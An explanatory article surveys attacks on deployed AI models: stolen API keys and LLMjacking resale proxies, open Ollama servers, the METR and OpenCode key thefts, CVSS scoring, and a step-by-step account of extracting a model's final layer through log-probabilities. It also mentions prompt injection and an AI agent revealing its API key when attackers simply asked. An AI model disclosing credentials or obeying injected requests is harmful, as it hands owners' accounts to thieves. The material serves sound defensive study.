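# How attacks on deployed AI models compare in ease and frequency: unauthorised access, model theft, denial of service and crafted inputs

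## What are the main attacks on a deployed model, and what makes one easier than another?

A deployed AI model is a trained model in use. People reach it through an application such as a chatbot, through an application programming interface (API, which lets one program send requests to another), or on a server an organisation runs for itself. Every request triggers inference, the computation that turns an input into an output, and somebody pays for the computing time. Some deployed models are classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate mail. Others are large language models (LLMs), which read and write text and, when used as agents, also operate tools such as a mailbox or a web browser.

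People who attack a deployed model may want computing time that someone else pays for, a copy of the model, a service outage, or an output the owner would not allow. How easily an attack works, how often it is tried and how much harm it does are separate matters, and a defender who confuses them can spend money on the wrong defences.

### From the account to the weights

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) reviews 120 studies of LLMs offered as cloud services and divides such a service into five layers: the model with its training data, the software that runs it, the interface, the application around it, and the output. Attackers usually come from outside, and the account is the outermost part of the service.

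A customer of a commercial model holds an API key, a string of characters sent with each request to identify the account to bill, so anyone who has the key can run up charges on that account. An access-control attack is the use of a model or its server by someone not entitled to it, through a stolen credential, an open endpoint (a server address that requires no password) or some other misconfiguration. Security researchers call it LLMjacking when the intruder runs a language model this way and leaves the victim with the bill. The intruder often resells the access. API abuse is a broader term for any use of the interface that breaks the owner's rules, including the use of stolen keys, fraudulent accounts and violations of the terms of service by paying customers. None of this requires the model to malfunction.

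The gateway is the next control after the key. It checks who is calling, limits the rate of requests, applies content policies and counts tokens, the word fragments that an LLM reads and writes. It also determines how much a caller sees. Some interfaces return only text, while others add log-probabilities, which express the model's estimate of how likely each candidate token is. Log-probabilities can help with model extraction, the recovery of a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. Zhou and colleagues recount how researchers used them to recover one layer of several production models, after which providers restricted the feature. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, does not require log-probabilities. It is a routine engineering method that counts as an attack when the owner's terms forbid it.

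Next, the application assembles the prompt from the builder's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and any material it has fetched, such as documents, web pages or tool results. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Zhou and colleagues attribute this weakness to the way the system prompt, the user's message and the fetched material all reach the model as tokens in one sequence, with nothing in current models to enforce which takes priority. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden.

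Deployed classifiers face their own kind of attack, called evasion, in which an attacker changes an input to make the model misclassify it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites altered stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed-limit signs.

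Once the prompt is complete, the serving software queues it, batches it with other customers' requests and runs it on shared processors. A resource-exhaustion attack is input or traffic that makes a model use far more computing than normal, slowing the service or raising its bill. An attacker can do this with a flood of requests or with a single prompt that keeps the model from ending its answer. Sharing also creates a privacy risk. Serving software often keeps the opening of a recent prompt in memory so that it can answer similar requests faster, and another customer can time the replies to test guesses about what someone else has typed.

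Weight theft means copying the weights, the file of parameters that makes up the model. Ordinary requests don't return this file, so a thief normally needs to break in or have an insider's help.

Far more kinds of attack start from the outer layers of a deployed system than from its centre. Of the 25 attack classes that Zhou and colleagues catalogue, 14 require only the ability to send queries, and 11 of those need only an exchange of plain text. Another three require only control over content that the model will read. However, the catalogue has no entry for a stolen key or a copied weight file, because it excludes general cloud security. A company that hosts its own model also has to build the outer layers itself, and without a gateway its serving software is exposed directly to the internet.

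### Where the classes overlap

Some of these names describe a method and others a goal, so several can apply to one incident. Model theft is a goal, which an attacker can reach by querying the model repeatedly or by breaking into the machine that holds the file. The two methods require different skills and defences. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, separates "model exfiltration" through queries from a direct leak of the running model and from a leak during development.

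A stolen key serves almost any purpose an attacker has. Its holder can use the model, resell the access, harvest outputs for distillation at the victim's expense, or run up charges until the victim's quota or money runs out. That last use is a denial of service by cost, although it exploits no flaw in the serving software. Indirect prompt injection can also belong to more than one category. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack that plants decoy puzzles on a web page, so that a model reading the page spends extra computing on them while its visible answer stays the same.

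One attack can also enable another. OWASP points out that many input attacks become much easier once the attacker can inspect the model, so an attacker may steal a model to prepare for an evasion attack. A thief might also find a key and sell it to someone who uses it to jailbreak the model. An incident collection could count this as one case of unauthorised access, as one jailbreak, or as both, and its totals will depend on that choice.

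### What "easy" means

Exploitability is how easily an attack succeeds, given the access, skill, money and luck it needs. For ordinary software the usual yardstick is FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), or CVSS, now in version 4.0. FIRST is a US-based non-profit that supports computer-security response teams. The system grades a flaw from 0 to 10 and rates exploitability apart from impact. Four of its exploitability metrics carry over most readily to AI systems:

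- Attack vector records how remote the attacker can be. The values run from Network, which includes the whole internet, through Adjacent and Local to Physical, which requires touching the device.
- Attack complexity is Low if the attacker need not get around any built-in protection and can expect repeatable success. It is High if the attacker must defeat such a protection or first obtain a secret specific to the target.
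- Privileges required is None, Low (an ordinary user's rights) or High (an administrator's).
- User interaction is None if the attacker can act alone, Passive if a victim must do something ordinary such as opening a page, and Active if the victim must take a deliberate step such as dismissing a warning.

A fifth metric, attack requirements, records whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The following values for six attacks on AI systems are based on a plain reading of the definitions.

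| Attack | Vector | Complexity | Privileges | User interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using an inference server that has no password | Network | Low | None | None |
| Using an API key found in public code | Network | Low | Low | None |
| Distilling a model through a self-registered account | Network | Low | None | None |
| Jailbreaking a chatbot through a self-registered account | Network | Low or High | None | None |
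| Injecting instructions by email | Network | Low or High | None | Passive, or None if the agent reads mail unprompted |
| Copying weights with a stolen administrator's login | Network | Low | High | None |

The rows make the attacks look more alike than they are. Distillation can take a very large number of queries followed by a training run, yet it gets the same values as accessing an open server, because none of the metrics counts money or labour. The API key row also leaves out most of the work, which is finding the key, because FIRST excludes how an attacker obtains credentials from the privileges metric. FIRST also says that accounts anyone can open for themselves generally do not count as a privilege. The two uncertain entries depend on whether a model's training to refuse counts as a built-in protection. There was little reason to settle that question in a standard for software flaws.

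A deeper mismatch arises because an LLM usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt may fail once and work the next time. Tests of such attacks therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three hundred give 95%. Real attempts are seldom fully independent, since a model that has refused a request once tends to refuse it again. A provider may also close the account long before the three-hundredth try. Still, where attempts take little effort, a low success rate protects much less than it seems to. OWASP recommends rate limits partly because they slow down the experimenting that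 many of these attacks depend on.

CVSS barely accounts for how many attempts an attack takes. FIRST states that the attack complexity metric does not reflect the time or the number of attempts an attack takes. The closest metric is attack requirements, which is set to Present for flaws that an attacker may have to try several times to exploit, such as a race between two processes. But that metric has only two values, so an attack that works half the time would get the same value as one that works once in ten thousand attempts.

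In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested how well CVSS and three other rating systems fit attacks on LLMs. They scored 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and model extraction. The scores varied so little between attacks that they judged many of the rating factors inadequate for the purpose. Their method may explain part of this similarity. Three LLMs assigned the values, which the researchers then averaged and rounded. Those steps tend to pull scores together, although the researchers also checked the reasoning by hand. The same procedure did reproduce the official CVSS values for seven of nine known software flaws. The sample had no category for stolen credentials or resource exhaustion, so the study does not show whether CVSS would separate those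 from the other attacks.

### Ease, frequency and damage

Prevalence is how often an attack occurs in practice, relative to a stated population of systems or incidents. It depends on exploitability, the number of reachable targets, whether a script can carry out the attack, and motive, so an easy attack may stay rare if attackers gain nothing from it.

In an invented example, attackers try one attack a million times in a year and succeed 1% of the time, which gives 10,000 successes. They try a second attack only a hundred times but succeed 90% of the time, which gives 90. The second attack is ninety times as exploitable, but the first produces more than a hundred times as many successes. Impact, the harm done by each success, can reverse the order again. If each success costs the victim $5 for the first attack and $100,000 for the second, the yearly losses are $50,000 and $9 million.

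Expected loss is the product of attempts, success rate and loss per success, and hardly any source measures all three. A laboratory test measures the success rate under conditions the researchers chose. A decoy server records attempts, and a breach survey counts successes that someone noticed and was willing to report. For ordinary software, FIRST separates frequency from severity with a second standard, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. It covers only publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities, so it provides no estimate for a leaked key or a new jailbreak.

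The amount of research on an attack is a poor guide to how often attackers use it, because researchers study what interests them and what they can test through an ordinary account. Of the studies Zhou and colleagues collected, 44.2% concern the model's behaviour, chiefly jailbreaks and prompt injection. The true share is probably higher, because they included only a sample of that literature. Availability and cost, together with two other goals, account for 13.3%.

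### Three catalogues, three ways of counting

Much of the published counting relies on one of three catalogues, and each divides the field on a different principle.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by whether the system is predictive or generative, and then by whether the attacker violates availability, integrity, privacy, the rules against misuse, or the supply chain. Because one method can serve several of these ends, their index lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, so a tally by heading could count a single injection four times. Model extraction has an entry under predictive systems but none under generative ones, although the models that rivals most want to distil are generative.

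ATLAS, a knowledge base run by the US non-profit MITRE, organises attacks by the attacker's successive goals, which it calls tactics, and the methods of reaching them, which it calls techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version. It also introduced a grade for the evidence behind each technique, with "Feasible" meaning that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The May 2026 release had about 101 techniques, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. The catalogue grew by about half in eight months because MITRE documented more methods, so the growth does not show that attacks became more frequent.

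OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications lists risks for people who build software. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 list, which starts with prompt injection, although few incidents have been recorded, and ends with improper output handling. The list also includes misinformation, which does not require an attacker.

Japan's AI Safety Institute has compared the catalogues entry by entry. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) sorts attacks by technical method into eleven types. One of these, prompt injection, corresponds to six entries in the NIST index and four techniques in ATLAS. The 2025 OWASP list gave prompt injection one heading and put leakage of the system prompt under another. Two reports on the same incidents can therefore give different figures for the share of attacks that are prompt injection.

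The use of a stolen API key has no entry in the NIST index and no heading of its own in OWASP's ten, so an analyst who sorted a year of incidents by either catalogue would have to put every case of LLMjacking under a heading meant for something else or leave it out. ATLAS covers more. Liaghati (2025), in *MITRE ATLAS*, presented recent attacks on the computing workloads that host AI systems, as distinct from the models.

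## How do attackers gain unauthorised use of a model?

An attacker can run a commercial language model at someone else's expense by using a working access key, a server that requires no key, another person's account, or an account opened under a false name. None of these methods requires deceiving the model. They differ in what the attacker must find beforehand and what the victim can see afterwards.

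### Stolen keys and cloud credentials

A provider usually does not check who wrote a request or on which computer, so a thief needs only the API key.

Programmers often leak API keys by writing them into their code during testing and then publishing the code. In 2023, a Discord user called Discodtehe collected OpenAI keys from Replit, a website for writing code together where projects are public by default. Vice's *People Are Pirating GPT-4 By Scraping Exposed API Keys* reports that Discodtehe claimed to have found over 1,000 working keys after looking at about half of the search results, and shared an account with a usage limit of $150,000. The claim is plausible. Dark Reading's *Cybercrooks Scrape OpenAI API Keys to Pirate GPT-4* (2023) reports that an employee of GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked secrets, opened a Replit account and found OpenAI keys in less than two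 minutes. GitGuardian put the number of leaked OpenAI keys on GitHub, the largest site for publishing code, at more than 50,000, though some had probably stopped working by then.

The word LLMjacking dates from May 2024, when researchers at the cloud-security company Sysdig caught intruders using stolen cloud credentials to reach language models. A cloud credential is the login a company's software uses to operate computing rented from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Depending on its permissions, it can give access to storage, databases and Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts models from Anthropic and other developers. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) traces the theft to a server running an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. The intruders broke in through a Laravel flaw that had been public since 2021 and copied the credentials they found on the server.

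The attackers then had to find out which models the credentials could use. Their script could test a credential against ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Microsoft's Azure. On Bedrock, they sent Claude a request with the maximum reply length set to minus one token. Bedrock rejects such a request without generating any text. A validation error means that the credential works and the account has the model switched on, while an access-denied error means that the credential can't use the model.

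The attackers also checked the account's logging settings. AWS records each call to a model, but it stores the prompts and replies only if the customer has turned on further logging. The software they used to share access, discussed below, does not accept AWS keys with this logging on, so thieves of this kind prefer accounts whose owners cannot read the prompts.

Nothing in a request made with a stolen credential marks it as theft. The credential is genuine and the request is well formed, so the provider's identity check works as intended and the provider charges the owner. A change in the volume of requests, the models requested or the network addresses they come from can reveal the theft, but only if someone is monitoring for it.

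Attackers grew bolder over the following months. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes intruders who enabled models that the account owner had never requested, although AWS requires an application for some of them. Others deleted the logging configuration instead of avoiding accounts that had one. When AWS introduced a new way of calling its models, attackers adopted it within 30 days, and alarms set up only for the older call would not have detected them.

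Sysdig also reported a tenfold increase in requests during July 2024. It counted more than 85,000 requests from attackers to Bedrock, of which 61,000 came within three hours on 11 July (between five and six a second) and 15,000 came on 24 July. A handful of heavy users could have produced those two bursts, which make up almost nine-tenths of the total, so the figure is better evidence of how fast a thief can spend than of how many thieves there were. Sysdig also found that the number of network addresses taking part in such attacks doubled over the first half of the year.

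### Servers left open to the internet

Some organisations and hobbyists run models on their own machines with free programs such as Ollama and vLLM. If the operator exposes the machine to the internet without requiring a login, anyone who knows the address can use the model.

Attackers can easily find server addresses. The search engines Shodan and Censys scan the internet and list the machines and services they find. Ollama normally uses port 11434, so one search returns a list of possible targets. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, a report from the company Pillar Security, found that attackers also look for interfaces that imitate OpenAI's on port 8000, development servers with public addresses, and customer-service chatbots with no login or request limit. Attempts to exploit a server begin within hours of its appearance in the search results.

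An intruder on an open server does not have to impersonate a legitimate user, because the software handles everyone's prompts in the same way. The owner may notice only that the model has become slow. A self-hosted model doesn't incur a charge for each token, so the owner instead loses capacity and electricity, or pays rent for processors that the intruder is using.

The number of such servers depends on how they are counted. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse exposed Ollama servers to power autonomous hacking tools* cites research by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys that identified 175,000 unique Ollama hosts in 130 countries. A total of unique hosts grows with the length of the scan, and it can be far larger than the number of servers open on any one day. Suppose that 20,000 servers are open at any moment, each stays open for 60 days, and a new one replaces each server that closes.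 A one-day scan would find 20,000 servers. A 360-day scan would find those 20,000 plus 120,000 replacements, for a total of 140,000. The longer scan may also count the same machine twice if its address changes.

The single-day figure better shows how many targets an attacker has today, while the cumulative figure better shows how many operators make the mistake over a year. Neither figure counts hijacked servers. Some exposed hosts also pose a danger beyond the loss of computing time, since many of the 175,000 advertised tool calling, which lets a model operate other programs.

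Attackers can use a model they have accessed without authorisation to attack someone else. In June 2026 Sysdig (2026) observed an intruder using the model on an open Ollama server to do the reasoning for an automated hacking tool, rather than chatting with the model or reselling access to it.

### Hijacked and invented accounts

People who use a chatbot through a website have no API key, but when they log in, the site gives their browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps them signed in from one page to the next. The token is almost as useful to an attacker as an API key, because anyone who copies it can continue the session from another computer.

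The usual tool for copying a session token is an infostealer, a type of malware that searches a computer for passwords, tokens and keys and sends them to its operator. Okta, which sells login systems, gives the example in *Inside the underground market for AI access* of a popular video game with an infostealer hidden inside. The thief then replays the token through a browser that disguises their device and a network of relays that hides their location. The site does not ask for a password again because the thief is using a session that the victim has already opened, as Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes.

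Anthropic told affected users that infostealer malware had captured their live Claude sessions, and that the malware came from elsewhere and did not exploit a flaw in Claude, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026). A subscription limits the victim's loss to the allowance already paid for, unless the victim has bought extra credits or allowed the account to buy them automatically.

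An attacker can also open an account under a false identity, which requires no victim. This takes an email address and whatever else the provider asks for at registration, such as a means of payment. The account's traffic looks legitimate because the provider has approved the customer. Such an account is useful to someone whom the provider has banned, who lives in a country it does not serve, or who wants to collect outputs for distillation. Attackers seldom open one to get free computing.

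### From shared keys to a resale market

A thief with a few hundred keys can sell access through a reverse proxy, a server that stands between the customers and the providers. The proxy forwards each request with a key from its pool and passes back the reply. Customers never see the keys, which they could otherwise resell or drain. A key may stop working at any time, but the operator can replace it without customers noticing.

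In the May 2024 intrusion, Brucato recognised the signature of an open-source program called OAI Reverse Proxy and suspected that the attackers meant to sell access. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) gives firmer evidence, reporting more than 20 such proxies. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and the maintainer of one version of the software had added it by the next day. Another proxy already held 55 DeepSeek keys.

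The operator of one proxy sold 30 days of access for $30 and left its statistics page open. The page showed that users had sent 132,651 prompts and used 2.2 billion tokens in about four and a half days. It listed their value as $21,868, but that figure used the input price for every token, and output costs more. Sysdig used the average of the two prices and got $49,596, which would be accurate only if there were as much output as input. Chat applications normally resend the earlier conversation with each new message, so there was probably more input than output, and the true value probably lay between the two figures.

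At the higher estimate, the proxy used about $10,800 of computing a day, while each customer paid $1 a day. A reseller who bought tokens at list price would have needed almost 11,000 subscribers to break even, but only 18 people were using the service when Sysdig looked. The service could charge so little only because the account owners were paying for the computing. Claude 3 Opus, which the proxy reached through AWS, accounted for $38,952 of the $49,596, and the proxy had a single AWS key at the time, so one account owner may have paid for most of it.

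Sysdig also estimates that such abuse could cost several hundred thousand dollars a month. That figure is based on prices obtained by asking ChatGPT, so it deserves much less weight than the proxy's counters.

The customers often wanted entertainment. About 95% of the content in the prompts Sysdig recorded in 2024 was role play, in which the user talks to the model as a fictional character, and most of it was sexual. One user was a student at a Russian university working on a degree project about chatbots, at a time when Amazon restricted its services in Russia. The recordings come only from attackers who had not checked whether logging was on, so the sample excludes more careful ones.

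By the winter of 2025–26 the trade had acquired a division of labour. Cohen and Fogel gave the name Operation Bizarre Bazaar to a campaign that they found with honeypots, decoy servers set up to record who attacks them and how. It had three parts:

- A network of automated scanners searched the internet for open Ollama and vLLM servers and for other unprotected AI interfaces.
- Machines linked to a website called silver.inc returned to the servers two to eight hours later on average, tried placeholder keys such as "sk-test", listed the available models and tested the quality of their answers.
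- The website sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price, advertised on Discord and Telegram, and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

At these discounts, usage worth $10,000 at list price brings the seller $4,000 to $6,000. Unlike a flat fee of $30, this income rises with every token customers use.

Open Ollama servers can't have supplied the whole catalogue. They normally run models that anyone may download, whereas most large commercial models are available only through their owners or a licensed cloud. Access to the commercial models has to come from stolen keys or unprotected applications that forward requests to someone's paid account.

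The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions at 972 a day, which implies about 36 days of recording. The total includes activity from outside Bizarre Bazaar, since Cohen and Fogel attribute 60% of the traffic in late January to a separate actor. That actor was looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. An intruder can use an open MCP server to reach a company's files, databases and internal programs, which are often worth more than the computing time. The link between silver.inc and the scanning rests partly on the delay of two to eight hours, which would also fit an operator who only reads public scan results. The evidence about who runs the site is more direct, since its administration panel displays a greeting in the name of "Hecker", but that name is only an alias.

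The gap in the catalogues affected how they classified the campaign. They could list it as cost harvesting under ATLAS, but under OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications they had to settle for prompt injection, excessive agency and system prompt leakage.

A month later Morin (2026), writing for Sysdig in *LLMjacking*, concluded that the attack no longer takes any technical skill, because anyone can buy the access. That is true only for buyers, because sellers still have to find keys and servers, test them and replace the ones that fail. Sysdig and Pillar Security both sell protection against this kind of abuse, so they have an interest in describing it as a growing industry, but the storefronts and price lists they found are evidence that somebody was trading.

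### Three weeks on METR's key

METR is a non-profit that tests the abilities of new AI models, often before their release. It has experience handling confidential access and had passed an outside review of its security controls. Attackers still took one of its API keys in March 2026 and used it for three weeks (METR, 2026).

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher controlled them through a web dashboard that was deliberately open to the internet, behind a Google login. The dashboard's code, written by an AI system, had a fail-open flaw, meaning that it let everyone in if the login check broke. The flaw disabled the login without warning and left the dashboard open for several days.

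METR suspects that the attackers found the dashboard by searching public lists of newly issued website certificates for names that suggested AI agents. They then got an agent's API key without using an exploit, by typing a request for the agent to reveal it. They also installed their own login key on the server so that they could return after the dashboard had closed.

The key gave access only to models that were already public. METR found no sign that the attackers had reached unreleased models or confidential data. The attackers used credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

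Several things kept anyone from noticing the unauthorised use. METR's evaluations consume very large numbers of tokens, so heavy use was normal. Its staff had learned to ignore strange rate-limit errors because they were used to seeing them, especially when testing unreleased models. Not all users could see rate-limited requests on the internal dashboard. METR was not paying for usage, so no bill arrived and no budget ran out. Keys of this type also could not be given a spending limit at the time.

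Spread over 21 days, $600,000 comes to about $28,600 a day. The natural comparison is with the worst case that Brucato calculated in 2024 for Claude 2. AWS allowed an account 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, and the average price of input and output was $0.016 per 1,000 tokens. A thief who used the full quota in four regions around the clock would therefore spend

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day.

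METR's attackers reached 62% of Sysdig's original 2024 worst-case estimate of daily losses and sustained that rate for three weeks. The comparison is loose because prices, quotas and models had all changed in the meantime. Sysdig raised its worst case to more than $100,000 a day when the more expensive Claude 3 Opus appeared. Still, the real loss shows that the original estimate was of the right order of magnitude.

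Smaller victims can lose money even faster. In February 2026 someone used a stolen Google API key to run up about $82,000 of Gemini charges in two days on the account of three developers in Mexico. Their monthly bill was normally $180. Maruccia reported in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that Google had not offered to reduce the charges.

| Case | Value of the usage | Period | Per day |
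|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated worst case for Claude 2 (2024) | none, hypothetical | one day | $46,080 |
| Resale proxy with several victims (by February 2025) | up to $49,596 | 4.6 days | $10,800 |
| Mexican developers' Gemini key (February 2026) | about $82,000 | 2 days | $41,000 |
| METR's key (from March 2026) | about $600,000 | 21 days | $28,600 |

These cases became public because the sums were unusually large, so they are weak evidence of the typical loss. In September 2026 Okta reported two more bills, one of nearly $1 million at an organisation and one of $25,000 for a software architect.

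Hackers targeted METR again in May. METR had received a tip that financially motivated hackers were after it, possibly to get access to the newest models. It then saw them try passwords leaked from other sites, scan each newly launched service and send deceptive messages to staff. The hackers also used AI agents to search for weaknesses. At the time, METR had accidentally exposed a database interface. The hackers tested it briefly, but METR's logs showed no sign that they found the flaw or read anything private.

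### The OpenCode breach and the word "distillation"

OpenCode is an open-source agent that writes software with whichever model the user connects to it. The company behind it also runs a hosted service, OpenCode Console, where teams can store their OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. Team members use the models through Console and never see the keys. This keeps the keys off individual laptops but puts many customers' keys in one place.

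On the night of 16 to 17 October 2026, an attacker entered an old system that the company was about to shut down. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026), the breach affected 1.4% of Console's users, but the company has not published how many people that is. People who used only the open-source program were safe, because their keys never reach the company's servers.

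OpenCode warned the affected users by email in the morning, but some had already heard from their providers. One developer had received spending alerts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before going to bed. Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) lists user-reported losses of $449, more than $700 and, at the highest, $1,700. Anthropic revoked the keys it considered compromised, Google suspended projects that showed signs of misuse, and OpenAI refunded the credits the attackers had used.

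Dax Raad, one of the company's founders, said that the AI models his team used to investigate the malicious code would not process it because it triggered their safety filters. The team made progress after OpenAI admitted it to a programme that gives verified defenders a less restricted model. Meanwhile, Raad said, the attackers kept trying to get in for 48 hours without a pause.

In its first announcement, OpenCode linked the breach to a "large scale distillation attack", which suggested that someone had stolen the keys to train a competing model on the answers. The phrase drew immediate objections. Nathan Lambert, a language model researcher, found it odd to call a cyberattack that steals API keys "distillation", and said the connection between the high volume of use and model training was unclear. Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* (2026)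 reproduces his post. Exame's *OpenCode relata ataque de destilação em massa e alerta usuários afetados* (2026) notes that the label was OpenCode's own and that the company offered no evidence that anyone had trained a model on the outputs.

Both sides could be partly right, because stolen keys would suit distillation well. They spread the queries over many unrelated customers, cost the thief nothing, and work in countries where the providers do not sell. But these features also suit a reseller, and either would be expected to spend quickly on many keys at once. The providers could probably tell the difference from the prompts. A training set needs large numbers of systematic questions, whereas the customers of a resale proxy send the mixture of role play and homework that Sysdig recorded. Until someone publishes such an analysis, the breach is confirmed as credential theft and API abuse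 but not as distillation.

### What the usual defences would have stopped

Security guides for model users tend to recommend the same few controls. The cases above allow a rough test of three of them: spending limits, short-lived keys, and logins that are on by default.

| Case | Spending cap | Short-lived key | Login on by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig's first case, 2024 | Limits the bill | Helps once the server is repaired | No effect, the credential was valid |
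| METR | Limits the loss, but was unavailable | Little help while the server was running | Prevents the theft, if it fails closed |
| OpenCode Console | Limits each user's loss | Helps, but conflicts with storing keys | Unknown, the way in is not public |
| Open Ollama server | No bill to cap | No key involved | Prevents free use by strangers |
| Hijacked chatbot session | Helps if automatic purchases are off | A shorter session gives the thief less time | No effect, the victim had logged in |

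A spending cap is the only one of the three that works even if nobody knows how the thief got in. A cap of $500 a month, almost three times their normal spending, would have limited the Mexican developers' loss to $500 instead of $82,000. A cap would help METR less, because an organisation that regularly uses huge numbers of tokens has to set it high. Even a cap of $5,000 a day would have let through $105,000 in three weeks. A cap also cuts off the rightful owner once the thief has reached it, so it limits the financial loss but interrupts the owner's work.

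Caps are easy to confuse with alerts, but an alert only sends a message and leaves the key working. The OpenCode user who saw three alerts at bedtime was lucky to be awake, and METR staff might have missed an alert among all the other warnings they had learned to ignore. After the incident, METR added spending alerts where it could. It also worked to remove the false alarms, which may matter as much.

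Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. Instead of keeping a permanent key, a program requests a temporary one and replaces it when it expires, a practice Sysdig recommends for cloud accounts. A key copied from public code would then expire before a reseller could sell it. Short-lived keys do much less against an intruder who remains on the machine. METR's attackers had installed their own login on the researcher's server, so they could have fetched a new key each time the old one expired, until someone shut down the server.

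OpenCode's position was even harder because Console holds customers' keys and uses them on their behalf. A key that expires every hour is useless to such a service unless the provider offers a way to renew it. But the company could have deleted the keys from the old system before leaving it to be dismantled. Customers can reduce the risk by using a separate key for each service and setting a low limit on each. The security firm Safeguard also advises users to test that revoked keys no longer work, and not to assume a key is safe because its usage looks normal, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

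Requiring a login has the clearest effect. It would keep strangers off the open servers that Bizarre Bazaar's scanners collected, and Cohen and Fogel expect it to eliminate opportunistic attacks of this kind. That is a little optimistic, because METR's researcher had set up a Google login and the code around it silently let everyone through. A login requirement protects only if the program stops working when the check is missing, and if somebody tests it from outside, as a stranger would. METR now reviews the security of any application before a researcher puts it on the internet, and it has moved its public services to an environment separate from its internal systems.

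None of these measures stops an attacker who has stolen a logged-in session, because the real user has already passed every check. The provider is better placed than the customer to spot this, because it can compare the session's behaviour with the user's earlier habits. According to Okta, some AI providers now log out accounts that show signs of abuse and remove the stored payment card, which ends both the theft and the risk of further charges.

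## How are models stolen?

Someone who runs a model on a stolen key loses access as soon as the owner cancels the key. A thief who wants to keep the model needs a copy, and can try to get one by calculating the weights from the model's answers (parameter extraction), training another model on those answers (distillation), or copying the weight file.

The copies differ greatly in quality. A stolen file performs exactly like the original because it contains the same weights, while a distilled model has different weights and may perform much worse than the model it imitates. Parameter extraction has so far recovered only one layer of a commercial LLM.

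### Calculating weights from answers

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered exact parameters of commercial language models through the ordinary API (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). Their method exploits the model's last step, which chooses the next token.

Before that step, the model has condensed the prompt *p* into a list of *h* numbers called the hidden state, written *g*(*p*). The number *h* is the model's width. The last layer is a matrix **W** with one row for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary, and it turns the hidden state into one score, or logit, per token:

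*z* = **W** · *g*(*p*)

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. In the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA model, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is 4,096, so each answer comes with 32,000 scores determined by only 4,096 numbers. With a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of two, each set of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, and all the points would lie on one plane. Anyone who plotted enough of them would see the plane and know that the width was two. The tilt of the plane would also reveal something about **W**.

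In higher dimensions the attack runs as follows:

1. Send more than *h* random prompts and record the full list of scores for each, as the columns of a matrix **Q**.
2. Compute the singular values of **Q**, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction.
3. Count the large ones. Their number is the width, because beyond it only rounding errors remain.
4. Use the same decomposition, **Q** = **UΣV**ᵀ, to obtain **UΣ**, which equals **W** · **G** for some unknown *h* × *h* matrix **G**.

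Carlini and colleagues first tried this on models with public weights. For Pythia 1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the count rose with the number of prompts until it reached 2,048. For GPT-2 Small, it stopped at 757 because the model uses only 757 of its official 768 dimensions.

Because the matrix **G** is unknown, the attacker can find the plane but not the axes the model's owner used for it. More queries can't remove this uncertainty, because a different **W** gives identical answers if the rest of the model changes to compensate.

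No commercial API displayed all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a "logit bias", a bonus that makes chosen tokens more likely. An attacker could add a large bonus *B* to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the token *R* that was already the likeliest. If *y* is the reported log-probability, then for each boosted token *i*

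*z*ᵢ − *z*ᴿ = *y*ᵢ − *y*ᴿ − *B*.

The term that converts scores into probabilities is the same for both tokens, so it cancels. Each request reveals four scores, so a model with the dimensions of the smallest LLaMA would take 8,000 requests per prompt and about 33 million in all.

Extracting the last layer cost $4 in queries for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage, and OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers paid $200 to find the width of one version and $800 for another. To protect the weights, they did not extract the layer, but they estimated that doing so would have cost $2,000 for the first version and $8,000 for the second. The often-quoted figure of under $2,000 applies only to the cheaper version.

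These prices don't account for the time needed to send the requests. Extracting Ada's layer took up to 20 million requests, and the estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo was up to 400 million. At 1,000 requests a minute, 20 million requests take about two weeks and 400 million take about nine months.

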